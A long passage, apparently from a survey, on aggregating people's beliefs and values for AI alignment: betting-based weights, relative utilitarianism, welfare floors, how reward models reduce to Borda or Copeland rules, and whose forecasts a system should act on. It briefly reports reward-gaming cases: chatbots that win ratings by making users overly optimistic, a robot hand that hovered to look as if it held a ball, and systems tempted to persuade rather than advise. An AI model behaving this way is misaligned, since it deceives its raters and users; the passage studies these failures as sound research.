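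Such a run would be unlikely even if Alice's forecasts were right. If 60% of the events happen, as she expects, then after ten events the four failures cancel four of the six successes, and her weight is only 69%. After about fifty events, it would reach 98%. Alice's forecasts only need to be less wrong than Bob's, and over a long enough period even a slight advantage gives her nearly all the weight.

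How much Bob loses depends on the utilities as well as the weights. If the robot could cut the cake anywhere, and each person's utility were the logarithm of their share, the robot would give each person a share equal to their weight, so Bob would get about 2% of the cake.

The events need not be related to the decision. Critch and Russell compare the process to a bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. In Critch's version of the cake example, Alice and Bob disagree only about whether the robot's sensors will give the cake a red or a green tint. So someone who understood the robot's camera slightly better could gain influence over decisions about schools or hospitals. Dietrich's rule doesn't have this effect, because its weights can depend on people's utilities but not on their beliefs.

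Markets can produce a similar drift. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* describes the standard argument that prices eventually reflect only the beliefs of the most accurate trader. It also shows that traders can avoid this outcome by learning from prices, even naively. They then become more accurate, and prices can become more accurate than the best trader. In Critch and Russell's model, by contrast, Alice and Bob learn from what the robot observes but not from each other.

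In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a small agent that works this way. It moves around a grid representing a frozen lake. The first principal wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that one move in five slips to a neighbouring square.

On a grid where moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each successful move multiplied the odds in the first principal's favour by 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. After eight moves, the odds had grown by a factor of about 6, and the agent turned towards goal 1. On a slippery grid, the agent slipped on its first move. The first principal had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero and could never recover.

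Desai and colleagues then estimated how the losing principal would feel about the arrangement at each step, by running 100 simulations of a world that matched the loser's beliefs. The second principal's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. The first principal's collapsed after the slip. Desai and colleagues warn that the loser may be tempted to end the cooperation. The experiment is too simple to show what real people would do, but it exposes a weakness in the case for such agents, since a bet that makes people more willing to sign an agreement also gives the loser a reason to break it.

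### Whether to settle the bets

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still don't want to change their own, an assumption Critch calls critical. Suppose Bob has secretly looked at the cake. If Alice knew this, she would treat his 90% as evidence and abandon the bet. A robot that held her to her original forecast would transfer cake to the person with better information. Critch suggests that Alice might instead give up some of her weight in exchange for what Bob knows, but he leaves the terms of the trade to future work.

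A machine that learns from the separate choices of millions of people can't make this assumption. Most of them have never heard each other's reasons, and many of their disagreements would disappear if they talked, so the machine would be settling bets that nobody had knowingly made.

Even well-informed people might regret the bet. The two halves of the cake are worth 40 units of utility in total and the whole cake only 30, so betting loses 10 units whatever the colour. Alice prefers the bet to a split only if she thinks a red cake is more than two thirds likely, and Bob only if he thinks it is less than one third likely. No single belief could justify the bet to both, so it fails the no-betting condition of Gilboa and colleagues. *A case for incomplete markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2018) explores how society might benefit from restricting such trades. A defender of the bet can reply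 that Alice and Bob know all this and still want to go ahead. *Regulation based on differences in beliefs* also shows how hard it is to forbid only some such trades consistently.

Seidenfeld objects that bargaining is not the same as reaching a consensus, and the example of the two doctors shows why this matters. If they start with equal weights, the theorem implies that they should choose the patient's drug by the weather in China. This works as a bargain over who gets to decide, since both doctors prefer it to tossing a coin, but it makes no sense as a joint medical opinion. Alice and Bob at least have something to trade because they want different things, whereas the doctors want the same thing and disagree only about how to get it.

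People may also have a reason to lie about their beliefs. In a published review for the machine-learning conference NIPS (2018), one referee of the paper by Desai and colleagues thought that the rule would discourage cheating, because people gain by reporting beliefs that predict the observations well. The cake example shows that this is not generally true. Suppose Bob reports his beliefs honestly but Alice says that she considers red and green equally likely. If the cake is red, her weight is 0.5 / 0.6 = 83% and she gets all of it. If it is green, her weight is 0.5 / 1.4 = 36%, which is just enough to make the robot split it. By her real beliefs, she now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of 27. Bob expects 18, less than he would get if the robot always split the cake.

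Alice's lie has the same effect as honest reports would if her starting weight were between 82% and 95%. The theorem permits such weights, and even permits a robot that ignores Bob completely, since no other policy would be better for Alice. Critch therefore says that Pareto optimality is not enough. An acceptable agreement must also give each side at least what it could get without one, and the principals must find a way to learn each other's true beliefs and utilities.

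Another NIPS referee doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often prefer a fair result to an efficient but lopsided one. The referee also thought principals might be unable or unwilling to state their beliefs precisely enough. Both problems seem worse for a large population than for two negotiators with lawyers.

Critch and Russell wanted to make sharing a powerful AI system more attractive to two negotiating countries than racing to build separate ones. If each country can walk away, an offer that both value at 27 may succeed where one they value at 20 fails. This is a good reason to settle bets that the countries have knowingly made, but a weak reason to do the same for people who never took part in a negotiation.

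A designer who doesn't want members to gain influence over the group's values by predicting accurately can let evidence change only the group's beliefs. Pivato supports this division in *Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence*, using a Pareto principle that covers only preferences that remain stable in the long run as people learn. The principle requires the group's values to be utilitarian but doesn't tie its beliefs to those of its members. The group could then pool forecasts once, shift the weights on them as evidence came in, and leave the weights on utilities alone. With equal weights on utilities, it would split the cake between Alice and Bob whatever its colour, although both would have preferred to bet on the colour.

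## Weights, scales and who is represented

Giving everyone's utilities equal weight has no meaning until someone chooses a scale for each person's utilities. Harsanyi's theorem and its successors do not determine the scales or the weights.

For a large population, this freedom can leave the theorems with little content. In *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, the economist Florian Brandl notes that if a group has at least as many members as there are outcomes, typically every possible utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, though some weights may be negative. Requiring positive weights rules out the strangest of these functions, but the group's utility function can still be arbitrarily close to that of a single member.

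### Comparing one person's gain with another's

Adding utilities requires comparing differences, such as how much Mara gains from a lake and how much Tomas loses. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* distinguishes this from comparing levels, such as whether Mara is better off than Tomas, and explains that choices alone can't settle whose preference is stronger.

Two people with different rulers can compare them by measuring the same table. In 1957, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa wrote that utility seems to have no such "outside thing". *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) tries to supply one. Its common unit is a change that raises everyone's utility by the same number, whatever the starting point. Money would work if an extra dollar were worth the same to each person, however much they already had.

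Caradonna and Raines show that when people follow expected utility, several well-known aggregation rules differ only in their choice of unit. These include Harsanyi's sum and the Nash rule, which multiplies people's gains instead of adding them. The same preferences can therefore allow several units that lead to different decisions, and picking one requires further economic or ethical argument.

### Brandl's rule

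*Relative utilitarianism* sets each person's worst outcome at 0 and best outcome at 1, then adds the utilities up. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived it from weakened versions of Arrow's axioms, for gambles with known odds. Brandl extends it to people with different beliefs:

p₀ = (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n, and u₀ = u₁ + … + uₙ,

where every u runs from 0 to 1. The rule leaves out anyone who is indifferent between all acts. Brandl derives it from six conditions:

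- If everyone is indifferent between all acts, so is the group.
- No member can impose a belief on the group. The group may share one member's belief only if it would have held that belief without the member.
- Small changes in people's preferences cause only small changes in the group's.
- Swapping two people's preferences leaves the group's ranking unchanged (*anonymity*).
- Suppose the group is indifferent between two acts, and one member is indifferent between all acts. If that member comes to prefer one of the two, so must the group, provided the member's new belief and the group's old belief agree on the chances of each act's outcomes (*restricted monotonicity*).
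- Suppose a set of acts is rich enough that everyone considers any act outside it exactly as good as some act inside. The group's ranking within the set must then depend only on people's preferences within the set (*independence of redundant acts*).

The first and fifth conditions imply the restricted Pareto condition, so the group's belief and utility must be weighted sums. Restricted monotonicity also implies that when an indifferent member acquires preferences, the group's new belief is a mix of its old belief and that member's belief. The other members' relative weights stay the same, so a person's weights can depend only on that person's own preferences. Independence of redundant acts then makes the weights constant, and anonymity makes them equal.

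The theorem requires at least three people and four outcomes, and it excludes groups in which everyone's utilities are either identical or exact opposites. Hylland and Zeckhauser assume that probabilities and utilities are aggregated separately, whereas Brandl derives this from the theorem's conditions.

The rule still rejects the project, although Ann and Ben both favor it. On the new scale, each of them values the project's better outcome at 1, its worse outcome at 0 and the status quo at two thirds. The project's summed utility is 1 whatever happens, while the status quo scores 1.33. Brandl contrasts this with a rule by Yves Sprumont, which uses the same scale but computes each person's expected utility with that person's own belief. The project then scores 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 and goes ahead.

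### How an option nobody wants can change the result

Suppose Ann and Ben now must choose between two certain outcomes, a and b. Ann values a at 10 and b at 0, while Ben values a at 0 and b at 8. After scaling, each gains 1 from getting their preferred outcome, so a and b tie. Then someone adds an outcome c, which Ann values at −90 and Ben at 0.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's utility | 10 | 0 | −90 |
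| Ben's utility | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Scaled sum without c | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | |
| Scaled sum with c | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Now b wins easily, although nobody would choose c and nobody has changed their mind about a or b. No lottery between a and b is as bad for Ann as c, so c is not redundant and Brandl's last condition allows this result. Adding an outcome worth 5 to Ann and 4 to Ben instead would change nothing, because both would consider it as good as a coin toss between a and b.

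Dhillon and Mertens think a comparison of this kind has to draw on other alternatives, so they drop Arrow's requirement that only preferences between a and b matter. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, defend the idea with an example of five children. One plan gives four healthy children 1,001 toys each and lets a sick child die. The other gives them 1,000 toys each and saves the sick child. If only these two plans set the scale, the first wins by 4 to 1. If the scale also includes outcomes in which each healthy child dies, the extra toy counts for almost nothing and the second plan wins by about 5 to 4.

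The defence works for the children because we already know that a toy matters less than a life. Ann's case is less clear, because her horror of c may show either that she cares little about the difference between a and b or that she feels everything more strongly than Ben does. Relative utilitarianism rules out the second reading by assumption.

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, add to Harsanyi's conditions the requirement that the group be indifferent when only two people care about a choice and their preferences are opposed and equally strong. They measure strength by the change in a person's chance of getting their best outcome instead of their worst. Together, the conditions imply equal weights for everyone's utilities on the 0 to 1 scale. This treats everyone as having the same capacity for well-being even if they don't, which Karni and Weymark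 present as an ethical judgment.

A designer also has to decide which outcomes set the scale. Peitler and Schlag give one theorem for scaling to the options currently available and another for scaling to everything that could ever be available. The first approach can go in circles. With only two options, everyone gives 1 to the one they prefer and 0 to the other, so the rule becomes majority voting. Suppose three residents rank the options as follows:

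- lake, cliffs, field
- cliffs, field, lake
- field, lake, cliffs

The lake then beats the cliffs, the cliffs beat the field, and the field beats the lake, each by 2 to 1. The second approach avoids this but gives power to whoever writes the list of possible outcomes. Ben, for example, would benefit from adding outcomes that Ann dreads.

Another way to treat people alike, besides fixing the range of their utilities, is to equalise the variance. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, which is mainly about weighing moral theories, argues for this as a way to give everyone an "equal say". Suppose ten outcomes are equally likely to be available. Mara likes one and is indifferent between the other nine. Tomas likes five of those nine and is indifferent between the rest. On the 0 to 1 scale, each gains 1 from getting their way. With equal variances,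 Mara gains 3.3 and Tomas 2, so she wins whenever her one outcome competes with one of his. Her larger gain compensates her for having no stake in most decisions. Both scales are simple and impartial, so impartiality alone isn't enough to choose between them.

### What the excluded person loses

Several of the earlier theorems leave somebody out, but being left out does not always mean the same thing.

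| Kind of exclusion | What the excluded person loses | What the person may keep |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow's dictator | Any say when the dictator has a strict preference, whatever people's preferences are | A say when the dictator is indifferent |
| Autocrat | The influence of both their belief and their utility, given the group's present views | Influence if people's views change and the group follows someone else |
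| Probability dictator only | The influence of their forecasts | Weight for their interests |
| Utility dictator only | Weight for their interests | The influence of their forecasts |
| Weight of zero | Weight for their interests | The benefit of sharing tastes with people who do count |

People living under an autocrat today are no better off than they would be under Arrow's dictator, except that the autocrat may lose power if people's views change.

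Losing influence over beliefs can even help a person. Of the two swimmers, Mara puts the chance of a wet winter at 70% and Ines puts it at 40%. If the town adopts Ines's forecast, it builds the playing field, which is worth 0.6 to Mara. If 40% is the better estimate, Mara benefits, because leaving the quarry open would have been worth only 0.4 to her. The town rejected her forecast but still tried to get her what she wants. If it acted only on a climber's tastes instead, better forecasts would only help it provide the cliffs the climber wants.

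A group can give someone zero weight without putting one person in charge. Among the three politicians who disagreed about state A, the group could count Ann and Carla and ignore Bob. In that theorem, Bob also loses the power to keep the group's forecasts within his own range. Even a tiny positive weight would help him on some questions. If only Bob cares about a road in his district, any positive weight is enough to get it built, but with zero weight, the group is indifferent.

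### Tests of fair representation

*AI alignment* is the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes it as partly a search for fair principles for including people's diverse values. The simplest candidate is to give everyone a positive weight. This guarantees little when people disagree, since a weight of one in a million would satisfy it.

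It can also be unclear whether someone has a positive weight. Karni and Weymark point out that Harsanyi's weights are not unique unless, for each person, there is some choice that only that person cares about. Suppose Olga values everything at the average of Mara's and Tomas's utilities. Giving all three residents of a town a weight of one third then produces the same utility function for the town as giving Mara and Tomas one half each and Olga nothing. In a town of ten thousand, many sets of weights could fit the same policy. Anyone using weights to test who is represented therefore has to examine the procedure that produced the policy as well as the policy itself.

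Including someone's beliefs in the group's belief set protects their forecasts rather than their interests, and the value of being included varies between decisions. A cautious town that keeps both swimmers' beliefs judges each plan by the more pessimistic forecast. It values the open quarry at 0.4 based on Ines's forecast, and Mara's has no effect. Mara's forecast would decide the value of a plan that succeeds only after a dry winter, because she expects that plan to fail.

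Another test is how the worst-off person fares. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) describes an early design for a value-learning machine that predicts how people would rate possible futures from 0 to 1. Hibbard considered having it maximise the lowest rating, as the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice suggests, but worried that it could then spend all its efforts on one inconsolable person. As a compromise, he averaged the ratings after passing them through a curve that gives more credit for raising low ones. If the ratings are expected-utility numbers, the machine may reject a gamble that everyone prefers, which is also a drawback of the council's equality bonus.

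### Drawing lots and setting floors

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study two further tests: giving everyone a chance of deciding, and limiting how much anyone can be harmed. In their model, an AI system repeatedly chooses between two options. Each person's utility for an option is a weighted sum of its features, and welfare measures how much better the person does than if the system chose at random. The system's behaviour then comes down to a short list of numbers, its *impact*, with one number for each feature:

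welfare of person i = θᵢ₁ψ₁ + θᵢ₂ψ₂ + … + θᵢₖψₖ.

Here θ describes what the person cares about and ψ is the impact. The achievable impacts form a convex set, so maximizing total welfare is a geometry problem.

A *random dictatorship* draws one person by lot, with probabilities fixed in advance, and does what that person wants. Nobody can gain by lying, because a person's stated preferences matter only if that person is drawn. If everyone has the same preferences, the system follows them. Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that a single model that varies its answers can give everyone the same expected welfare as the lottery, exactly or as closely as one likes, so the system does not need a separate model for each person.

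Drawing lots also keeps each person's beliefs together with their tastes, so Ann and Ben's project goes ahead whoever wins the draw. But a lottery can miss compromises. Suppose the town can pipe water into the quarry, pump it out, or level the quarry for a playing field. The town gets the lake if Mara is drawn and the cliffs if Tomas is drawn, so each has an expected utility of 0.5. Both would prefer the playing field, which gives each of them 0.6.

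Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss from random dictatorship, relative to the best achievable total, has no upper limit. Suppose option A is worth 1 to each of 99 people, option B is worth 1,000 to one other person, and all other values are 0. Always choosing B yields 1,000, and a fair coin toss yields about 550. Random dictatorship chooses A 99% of the time and yields only 108. This comparison assumes we can say that one person's gain is a thousand times another's. If each person's values were rescaled so that their worse option was 0 and their better option was 1, A would win by 99 to 1.

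The other approach sets a *welfare floor* for each person and maximises total welfare subject to the floors. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this amounts to maximising with new weights,

wᵢ + ηᵢ,

where the extra weight η is positive only for people who would otherwise fall below their floor. Suppose Mara has 80% of the weight and Tomas 20%, and the town can choose the lake, the cliffs, the playing field or a lottery between them. Without floors it chooses the lake, which is worth nothing to Tomas. If Tomas must get at least 0.3, the town tosses a fair coin between the lake and the field. Its score falls from 0.8 to 0.7, and η raises Tomas's share of the total weight from 20% to 40%.

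Floors can reward exaggeration, though. If Tomas claimed that the field was worth only 0.45 to him, the town would have to give it a two-thirds chance to reach his floor, which would raise his true expected utility from 0.3 to 0.4. The extra weights also depend on the available options, so the town's utility function may change from one decision to the next.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tried these methods on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared responses from language models. Maximising total welfare and drawing lots both left some people worse off than random choice would have. So did *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a standard method that trains a model on many people's pooled comparisons. With floors, nobody fell below the chosen level, but average welfare dropped as the floors rose. Most of this drop came from protecting a small number of people.

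The lottery lost only a limited share of the best total on these data and on data about kidney allocation, food donations and trolley problems. Cases like the one with 99 people and one person did not arise. But people with strong, unusual needs may be rare in such datasets, and the model can protect them only if its features capture what they care about.

The same method can set a floor for a group by using the group's average preference. This would protect a language community from a system that served it badly overall, but gains to some members could mask harm to others. Someone also has to choose the groups, the floors and the odds in any lottery. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that this concentrates power, but add that ordinary training already involves such a choice, since whoever recruits the people who give feedback decides how much each kind of person counts.

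### Do beliefs deserve equal weight?

Brandl's rule gives everyone's forecasts equal weight, as it does their interests. The objection is that forecasts, unlike tastes, can be wrong, and a resident who has studied the weather records may know better than Mara. Hibbard departs furthest from equal weighting of forecasts. He compares the ratings in his design to "one person, one vote", but leaves the predictions to the machine, which he expects to be more accurate than voters.

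Equal weighting also has an odd exception, because Brandl's rule leaves out people who are indifferent between all acts. A meteorologist with no interest in the quarry would have no say in predicting the winter's rain, while a swimmer who had never looked at a forecast would get full weight. Leaving out indifferent people makes sense in the theorem, since someone with no preferences makes no choices that could reveal a belief, but it is hard to defend as a way to predict rain.

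On the other hand, a person may be able to influence a decision only through their forecast. Mara and Ines want the same things from the quarry and disagree only about the winter. If the town ignores Mara's forecast, she has no effect on the decision, however much weight the town gives her interests. Whoever picks the approved forecasters could also steer the result while claiming to treat everyone's wishes equally. On many questions, such as the effects of a new technology over fifty years, nobody has a record that shows who forecasts best.

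These arguments support weighting people's beliefs equally as a safeguard, but they don't show that people are owed equal weight on their beliefs in the way they are owed equal concern for their interests. If Mara learned that Ines's forecasts were reliably better, she would have reason to want the town to use them, since she cares about the lake and not about having predicted it correctly, but she would have no such reason to accept less weight on her interests.

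Without anonymity, Brandl's other conditions allow each person two fixed positive weights, one for beliefs and one for utilities. A town could therefore keep the utility weights equal and give better forecasters more weight on beliefs. It would need a public way to identify them, such as comparing residents' past forecasts with the weather, and could use equal belief weights for questions without such a record.

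## How reward models combine people

The theorems assume that a group knows its members' preferences among acts, and often their probabilities and utilities too. Chatbot developers usually know much less. They show people a prompt with two possible answers and ask which is better. They then use many people's choices to fit a *reward model*, a function that gives every answer a single score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

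Developers often treat people's judgments as noisy measurements of a single scale of quality. When people really disagree, combining their judgments this way amounts to using a voting rule, although nobody chose it as one.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models use the *Bradley-Terry formula*. If d is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, then

predicted share of people who prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

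When two options have equal scores, each is expected to get 50% of the choices. The higher-scored option is expected to get 73% when the gap is 1 and 88% when the gap is 2. The developers pick the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

Suppose a town is training a chatbot to advise on its quarry, and 100 residents compare three answers. Sixty rank the lake first, the playing field second and the cliffs third. The other forty rank the field first, the cliffs second and the lake third.

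| Answer | Against lake | Against field | Against cliffs | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Field | 40% | | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| Cliffs | 40% | 0% | | 20% | −1.24 |

The average in the fifth column is the answer's *Borda score*, the chance that a random person prefers it to a random alternative. The field has the highest Borda score, so it gets the highest reward, although most residents prefer the lake to either alternative. The fitted scores predict that 58% of residents prefer the field to the lake, but only 40% do.

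If comparisons are unlimited and each answer can be given any score, the best-fitting scores always rank answers by Borda score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* gives a short proof. At the best fit, each answer's average predicted share against its rivals equals its average actual share. An answer with a higher fitted score has a higher predicted share against every rival, so the order by fitted score must match the order by Borda score. Ernst Zermelo found the underlying equation in 1929 while working on how to rank tournament players. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) stated the result for preference learning from people who differ in ways the data do not record.

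The Borda rule favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Critics say it rewards blandness. Whether that is a fault depends on the question, but few developers chose the rule for its merits.

Many developers also replace the split on each pair with the majority's choice before they fit the scores, a step that looks like cleaning the data. The reward model then ranks answers by how many pairs they win, which is *Copeland's rule*. The lake wins two pairs, the field one and the cliffs none, so the town's chatbot switches to recommending the lake.

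Further training can magnify small gaps in score. In the idealised case, it multiplies the chatbot's original probability of giving each answer by e^(β × score), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. β controls how far the chatbot may move from its starting point. If β is 10, the field's 0.31 lead in score multiplies its odds relative to the lake by about 20.

The result also depends on which answers the developers compare. If nobody had suggested the cliffs, the lake would have beaten the field by 60 to 40 under either rule. Arrow's theorem allows Borda-style learning to have no dictator because the method's ranking of the lake and the field depends on a third option.

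Language models make this worse because they produce many versions of the same answer. Suppose the sample contains four paraphrases of the lake answer instead of one, and residents are indifferent among them. The field's average against the other candidates falls to 52%, while each lake answer has 54%, so the lake wins. One remedy is to give less weight to answers that resemble many others in the sample, but developers then have to decide how to measure similarity.

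### When no single score fits

Ranking by Borda score never reverses a unanimous preference, because an answer that everyone prefers to another does at least as well as the other against every rival. Real reward models lack this guarantee because they can't set each answer's score independently of the others. They have to score answers that nobody has judged, so they calculate scores from features that answers share.

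Suppose that, of three answers, everyone likes the long one best, the short one second and the medium one last. A reward model that could use only length would fit most of these preferences by rewarding length, so it would wrongly rank the medium answer above the short one. Real models use far more features, but Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that, for every method in a broad family of fitting methods, there are features and a population for which the learned scores reverse a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy later showed that reweighting the comparisons can prevent this.

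This failure happens because one set of numbers has to fit too many comparisons at once. It can happen even when people agree about the facts, unlike the failure with Ann and Ben, where the averages combined one person's belief with another's taste.

Even a model that can give each answer any score cannot fit some other preferences. Suppose two thirds of people prefer the lake to the cliffs, two thirds prefer the cliffs to the field, and two thirds prefer the field to the lake. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a two-thirds share requires a score gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. The three gaps would have to add up to about 2.08, but the differences between three scores, taken in order around the loop, always add up to zero.

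Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study how such cycles interact with the features a reward model uses. They split the excess loss, meaning the amount by which a model's fit falls short of the best conceivable predictions, into two parts:

excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost.

The *embedding loss* comes from treating different answers as the same. The *agreement cost* arises because there may be no set of scores that fits the preferences among the answers the model does distinguish. If a model's features make the lake and the field identical, it has to predict an even split between them, and the cycle doesn't arise. If its features separate all three answers, the embedding loss disappears, but the cycle arises.

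Dong and colleagues prove that as features become richer, a lower bound on the embedding loss falls and a lower bound on the agreement cost rises. They also measured both on synthetic data and on people's preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot replies. As they added features, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

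Richer features can't worsen a reward model's best possible fit, because the model can still give the same score to two answers that the features distinguish. In the example with the cycle, the best total is the same with crude and rich features. If an intermediate level of detail fits best, the cause must therefore be how the scores were restricted or fitted. The decomposition doesn't imply that developers should keep reward models crude, but it does show that part of the error will remain however good the features become, because people's combined preferences do not form a ranking.

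### Two disputes with the same labels

A patient can take a medicine or rest. The medicine will either cure the patient, which is worth 1, or harm them. Resting is worth 0. Two pairs of people judge a chatbot's answers, "take the medicine" and "rest".

| | Chance of a cure | Value of the harm | Expected utility of the medicine | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, Nadia | 90% | −1 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | medicine |
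| First pair, Oscar | 20% | −1 | 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 | rest |
| Second pair, Priya | 50% | −0.2 | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | medicine |
| Second pair, Quentin | 50% | −2.2 | 0.5 − 1.1 = −0.6 | rest |

Each pair casts one vote for the medicine and one for rest, so a reward model scores the two answers equally in both cases. But Nadia and Oscar disagree about the medicine, while Priya and Quentin disagree about how bad the harm would be.

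Suppose a large trial shows that the medicine cures 60% of patients. If Nadia and Oscar both accept this, each values the medicine at 0.2 and their dispute is over. Priya now values it at 0.52 and Quentin at −0.28, so they still disagree. They would agree if the cure rate were below 17% or above 69%, but for any rate in between, they would disagree however good the evidence was.

The two disputes call for different responses from a chatbot. It could tell Nadia and Oscar about the trial. With Priya and Quentin, it would do better to ask what the patient fears most. Even the flawed method of averaging beliefs and utilities separately distinguishes the two cases, valuing the medicine at 0.1 for the first pair and −0.1 for the second. The reward model can't use this method because it has only one choice from each person, and choices alone don't separate beliefs from utilities.

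Votes also leave out how much people care. One comparison per person can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one that is evenly split between strong opposing views. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports a limit on how well any method can do with such data. Suppose everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and η measures how consistently people choose the answer they value more. In the worst case, the best answer's average utility is about η times that of the answer the reward model ranks highest, and possibly more. No method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee a ratio below about η/2 when η is large. The problem is harder when people are more consistent, because wavering between two answers shows that a person values them about equally.

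Collecting a little more information helps. Under some assumptions about how people's preferences vary, two comparisons from each person are enough to identify the types of people in the population. How long a person takes to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel. In the medicine example, one could ask people how likely they think a cure is.

### How raters' beliefs affect their feedback

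People usually rate answers before anyone can see whether the advice worked, so their ratings depend on their own forecasts. A chatbot trained on such ratings can score well by making users too optimistic. *RLHS* (2025) proposes a remedy called *hindsight simulation*, in which raters see a simulated outcome of following the advice before they give feedback. A second language model can also replace the human rater.

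This would work well for Nadia and Oscar if the simulator were accurate. Both would approve of the medicine when it cured the patient and disapprove when it did harm, so their different forecasts would no longer matter. But if raters only chose the better option in hindsight, their choices would hide the dispute between Priya and Quentin. Both would choose the medicine after a cure and rest after harm, so nobody could tell that the harm was eleven times worse for Quentin. If 60% of the simulated patients were cured, 60% of Quentin's choices would favour a medicine he doesn't want. Raters would need to report how satisfied they were, as they do in the consultancy chatbot example in *RLHS*.

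Raters can also be wrong about what an AI system has already done. In a 2017 case, a robot hand moved in front of a ball and appeared to be holding it. A person who approved of this did so because they thought the hand had grasped the ball. A learner that modeled this belief could reward grasping instead of hovering.

People's preferences also depend on what they believe the system can do. Someone who thinks a robot is clumsy may prefer that it take the long way round a cliff, but choose the short path for a robot they trust. In a human study, researchers primed people with different beliefs about an agent's capabilities, and the preferences they expressed changed by a statistically significant amount. The best-performing agents typically came from feedback based on beliefs close to a theoretical ideal. These results support the view that feedback mixes beliefs with values, but they concern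 beliefs about the agent's abilities and don't measure how far disagreements over medicines or policies come from different forecasts about the world.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) gives a more optimistic result for people who compare short stretches of an agent's behaviour. It assumes that they judge each stretch by the rewards they see plus the rewards they expect afterwards. Under this model, a learner can infer people's goals, whatever those people believe about the future. The result avoids the usual ambiguity by assuming a particular form for the choices, so it is only as reliable as that assumption.

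Some ratings may reflect neither a belief nor a value. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite decades of survey research in which people answered questions about which they had no stable opinion, or made up an opinion on the spot. The researchers looked for inconsistent raters in two datasets used to train chatbots. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved the average rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

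Removing the inconsistent raters' ratings shifted the averages much more than removing pure noise should have, so those raters evidently leaned in one direction. Keeping their ratings is therefore risky, but so is removing them, since someone who finds a question difficult may still have interests at stake. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend different remedies for different problems, such as rewriting questions that people interpret differently.

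### Whose forecasts should the system use?

Suppose a system has learned Oscar's utilities perfectly and believes that the medicine has a 90% chance of curing him. He still believes 20%. The system could rank acts in two ways:

- With its own forecast: the sum, over all states s, of p_system(s) × u_Oscar(f(s)).
- With Oscar's forecast: the sum, over all states s, of p_Oscar(s) × u_Oscar(f(s)).

The first gives the medicine a value of 0.8 and the second gives it −0.6. So a system that shares all of Oscar's values may still do something he firmly opposes.

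The blog post *Policy Alignment* defends the second approach. Its main example is a plan that an AI system expects to go well and people expect to go badly, with no time to test who is right. A system that used its own forecasts would carry out the plan. The post argues that the system should not carry it out, because people want a helper that does what they prefer. A technical advantage of this approach is that the system never has to separate beliefs from utilities.

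A commenter objected that if a system knew the winning lottery numbers, it should buy the ticket even if its owner, unaware of this, would rather it didn't. The post's author replied that the owner should think about policies instead of single acts. An owner who believes the system's lottery forecasts are reliable will endorse a policy of buying tickets when it is confident, and the system will buy, but one with good reason to think it is often confident but wrong about lotteries shouldn't want it to buy a ticket.

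That reply is convincing when people have some basis for judging how reliable the system is. Oscar valued the medicine at −0.6 only because he expected it to fail, and he might revise that figure if he learned that the system's medical forecasts had a good record. The reply is weaker when the system has no record, because people's distrust may be as unfounded as the system's confidence.

With a whole population, the choice of whose forecast to use determines which of the earlier results apply. Harsanyi's result applies if the system uses its own forecast for everyone, though with equal weights it would still reject Ann and Ben's project. A system that uses each person's own forecast would accept the project. If it also plans for future observations, it becomes Critch and Russell's agent, which gives more weight to people whose predictions prove more accurate.

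Explaining the forecast could narrow the gap between the two approaches. If Oscar sees the trial results and accepts them, both recommend the medicine. But a system that acts on people's beliefs also has an incentive to change them, and persuasion may be easier than giving good advice. Outsiders would need a way to check the explanations, such as comparing past forecasts with what happened. For an urgent, irreversible decision, a designer could let the system act only when both approaches favour the act. The system would then sometimes lose the benefit of a correct but unpopular forecast.

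### Leaving the objective uncertain

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that systems making high-stakes decisions should not have a single, complete objective at all. His argument starts from conflicts between ethical principles, which can arise even within one person's mind. He takes the main example from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, who studied how to compare populations of different sizes. Four principles each seem reasonable:

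- Raising everyone's welfare and adding extra people with lives worth living does not make a population worse.
- For any unequal population of a suitable kind, with enough people at the bottom, an equal population of the same size at a level in between is at least as good.
- If two populations are the same size and the first is perfectly equal, the first is better if everyone in it is better off.
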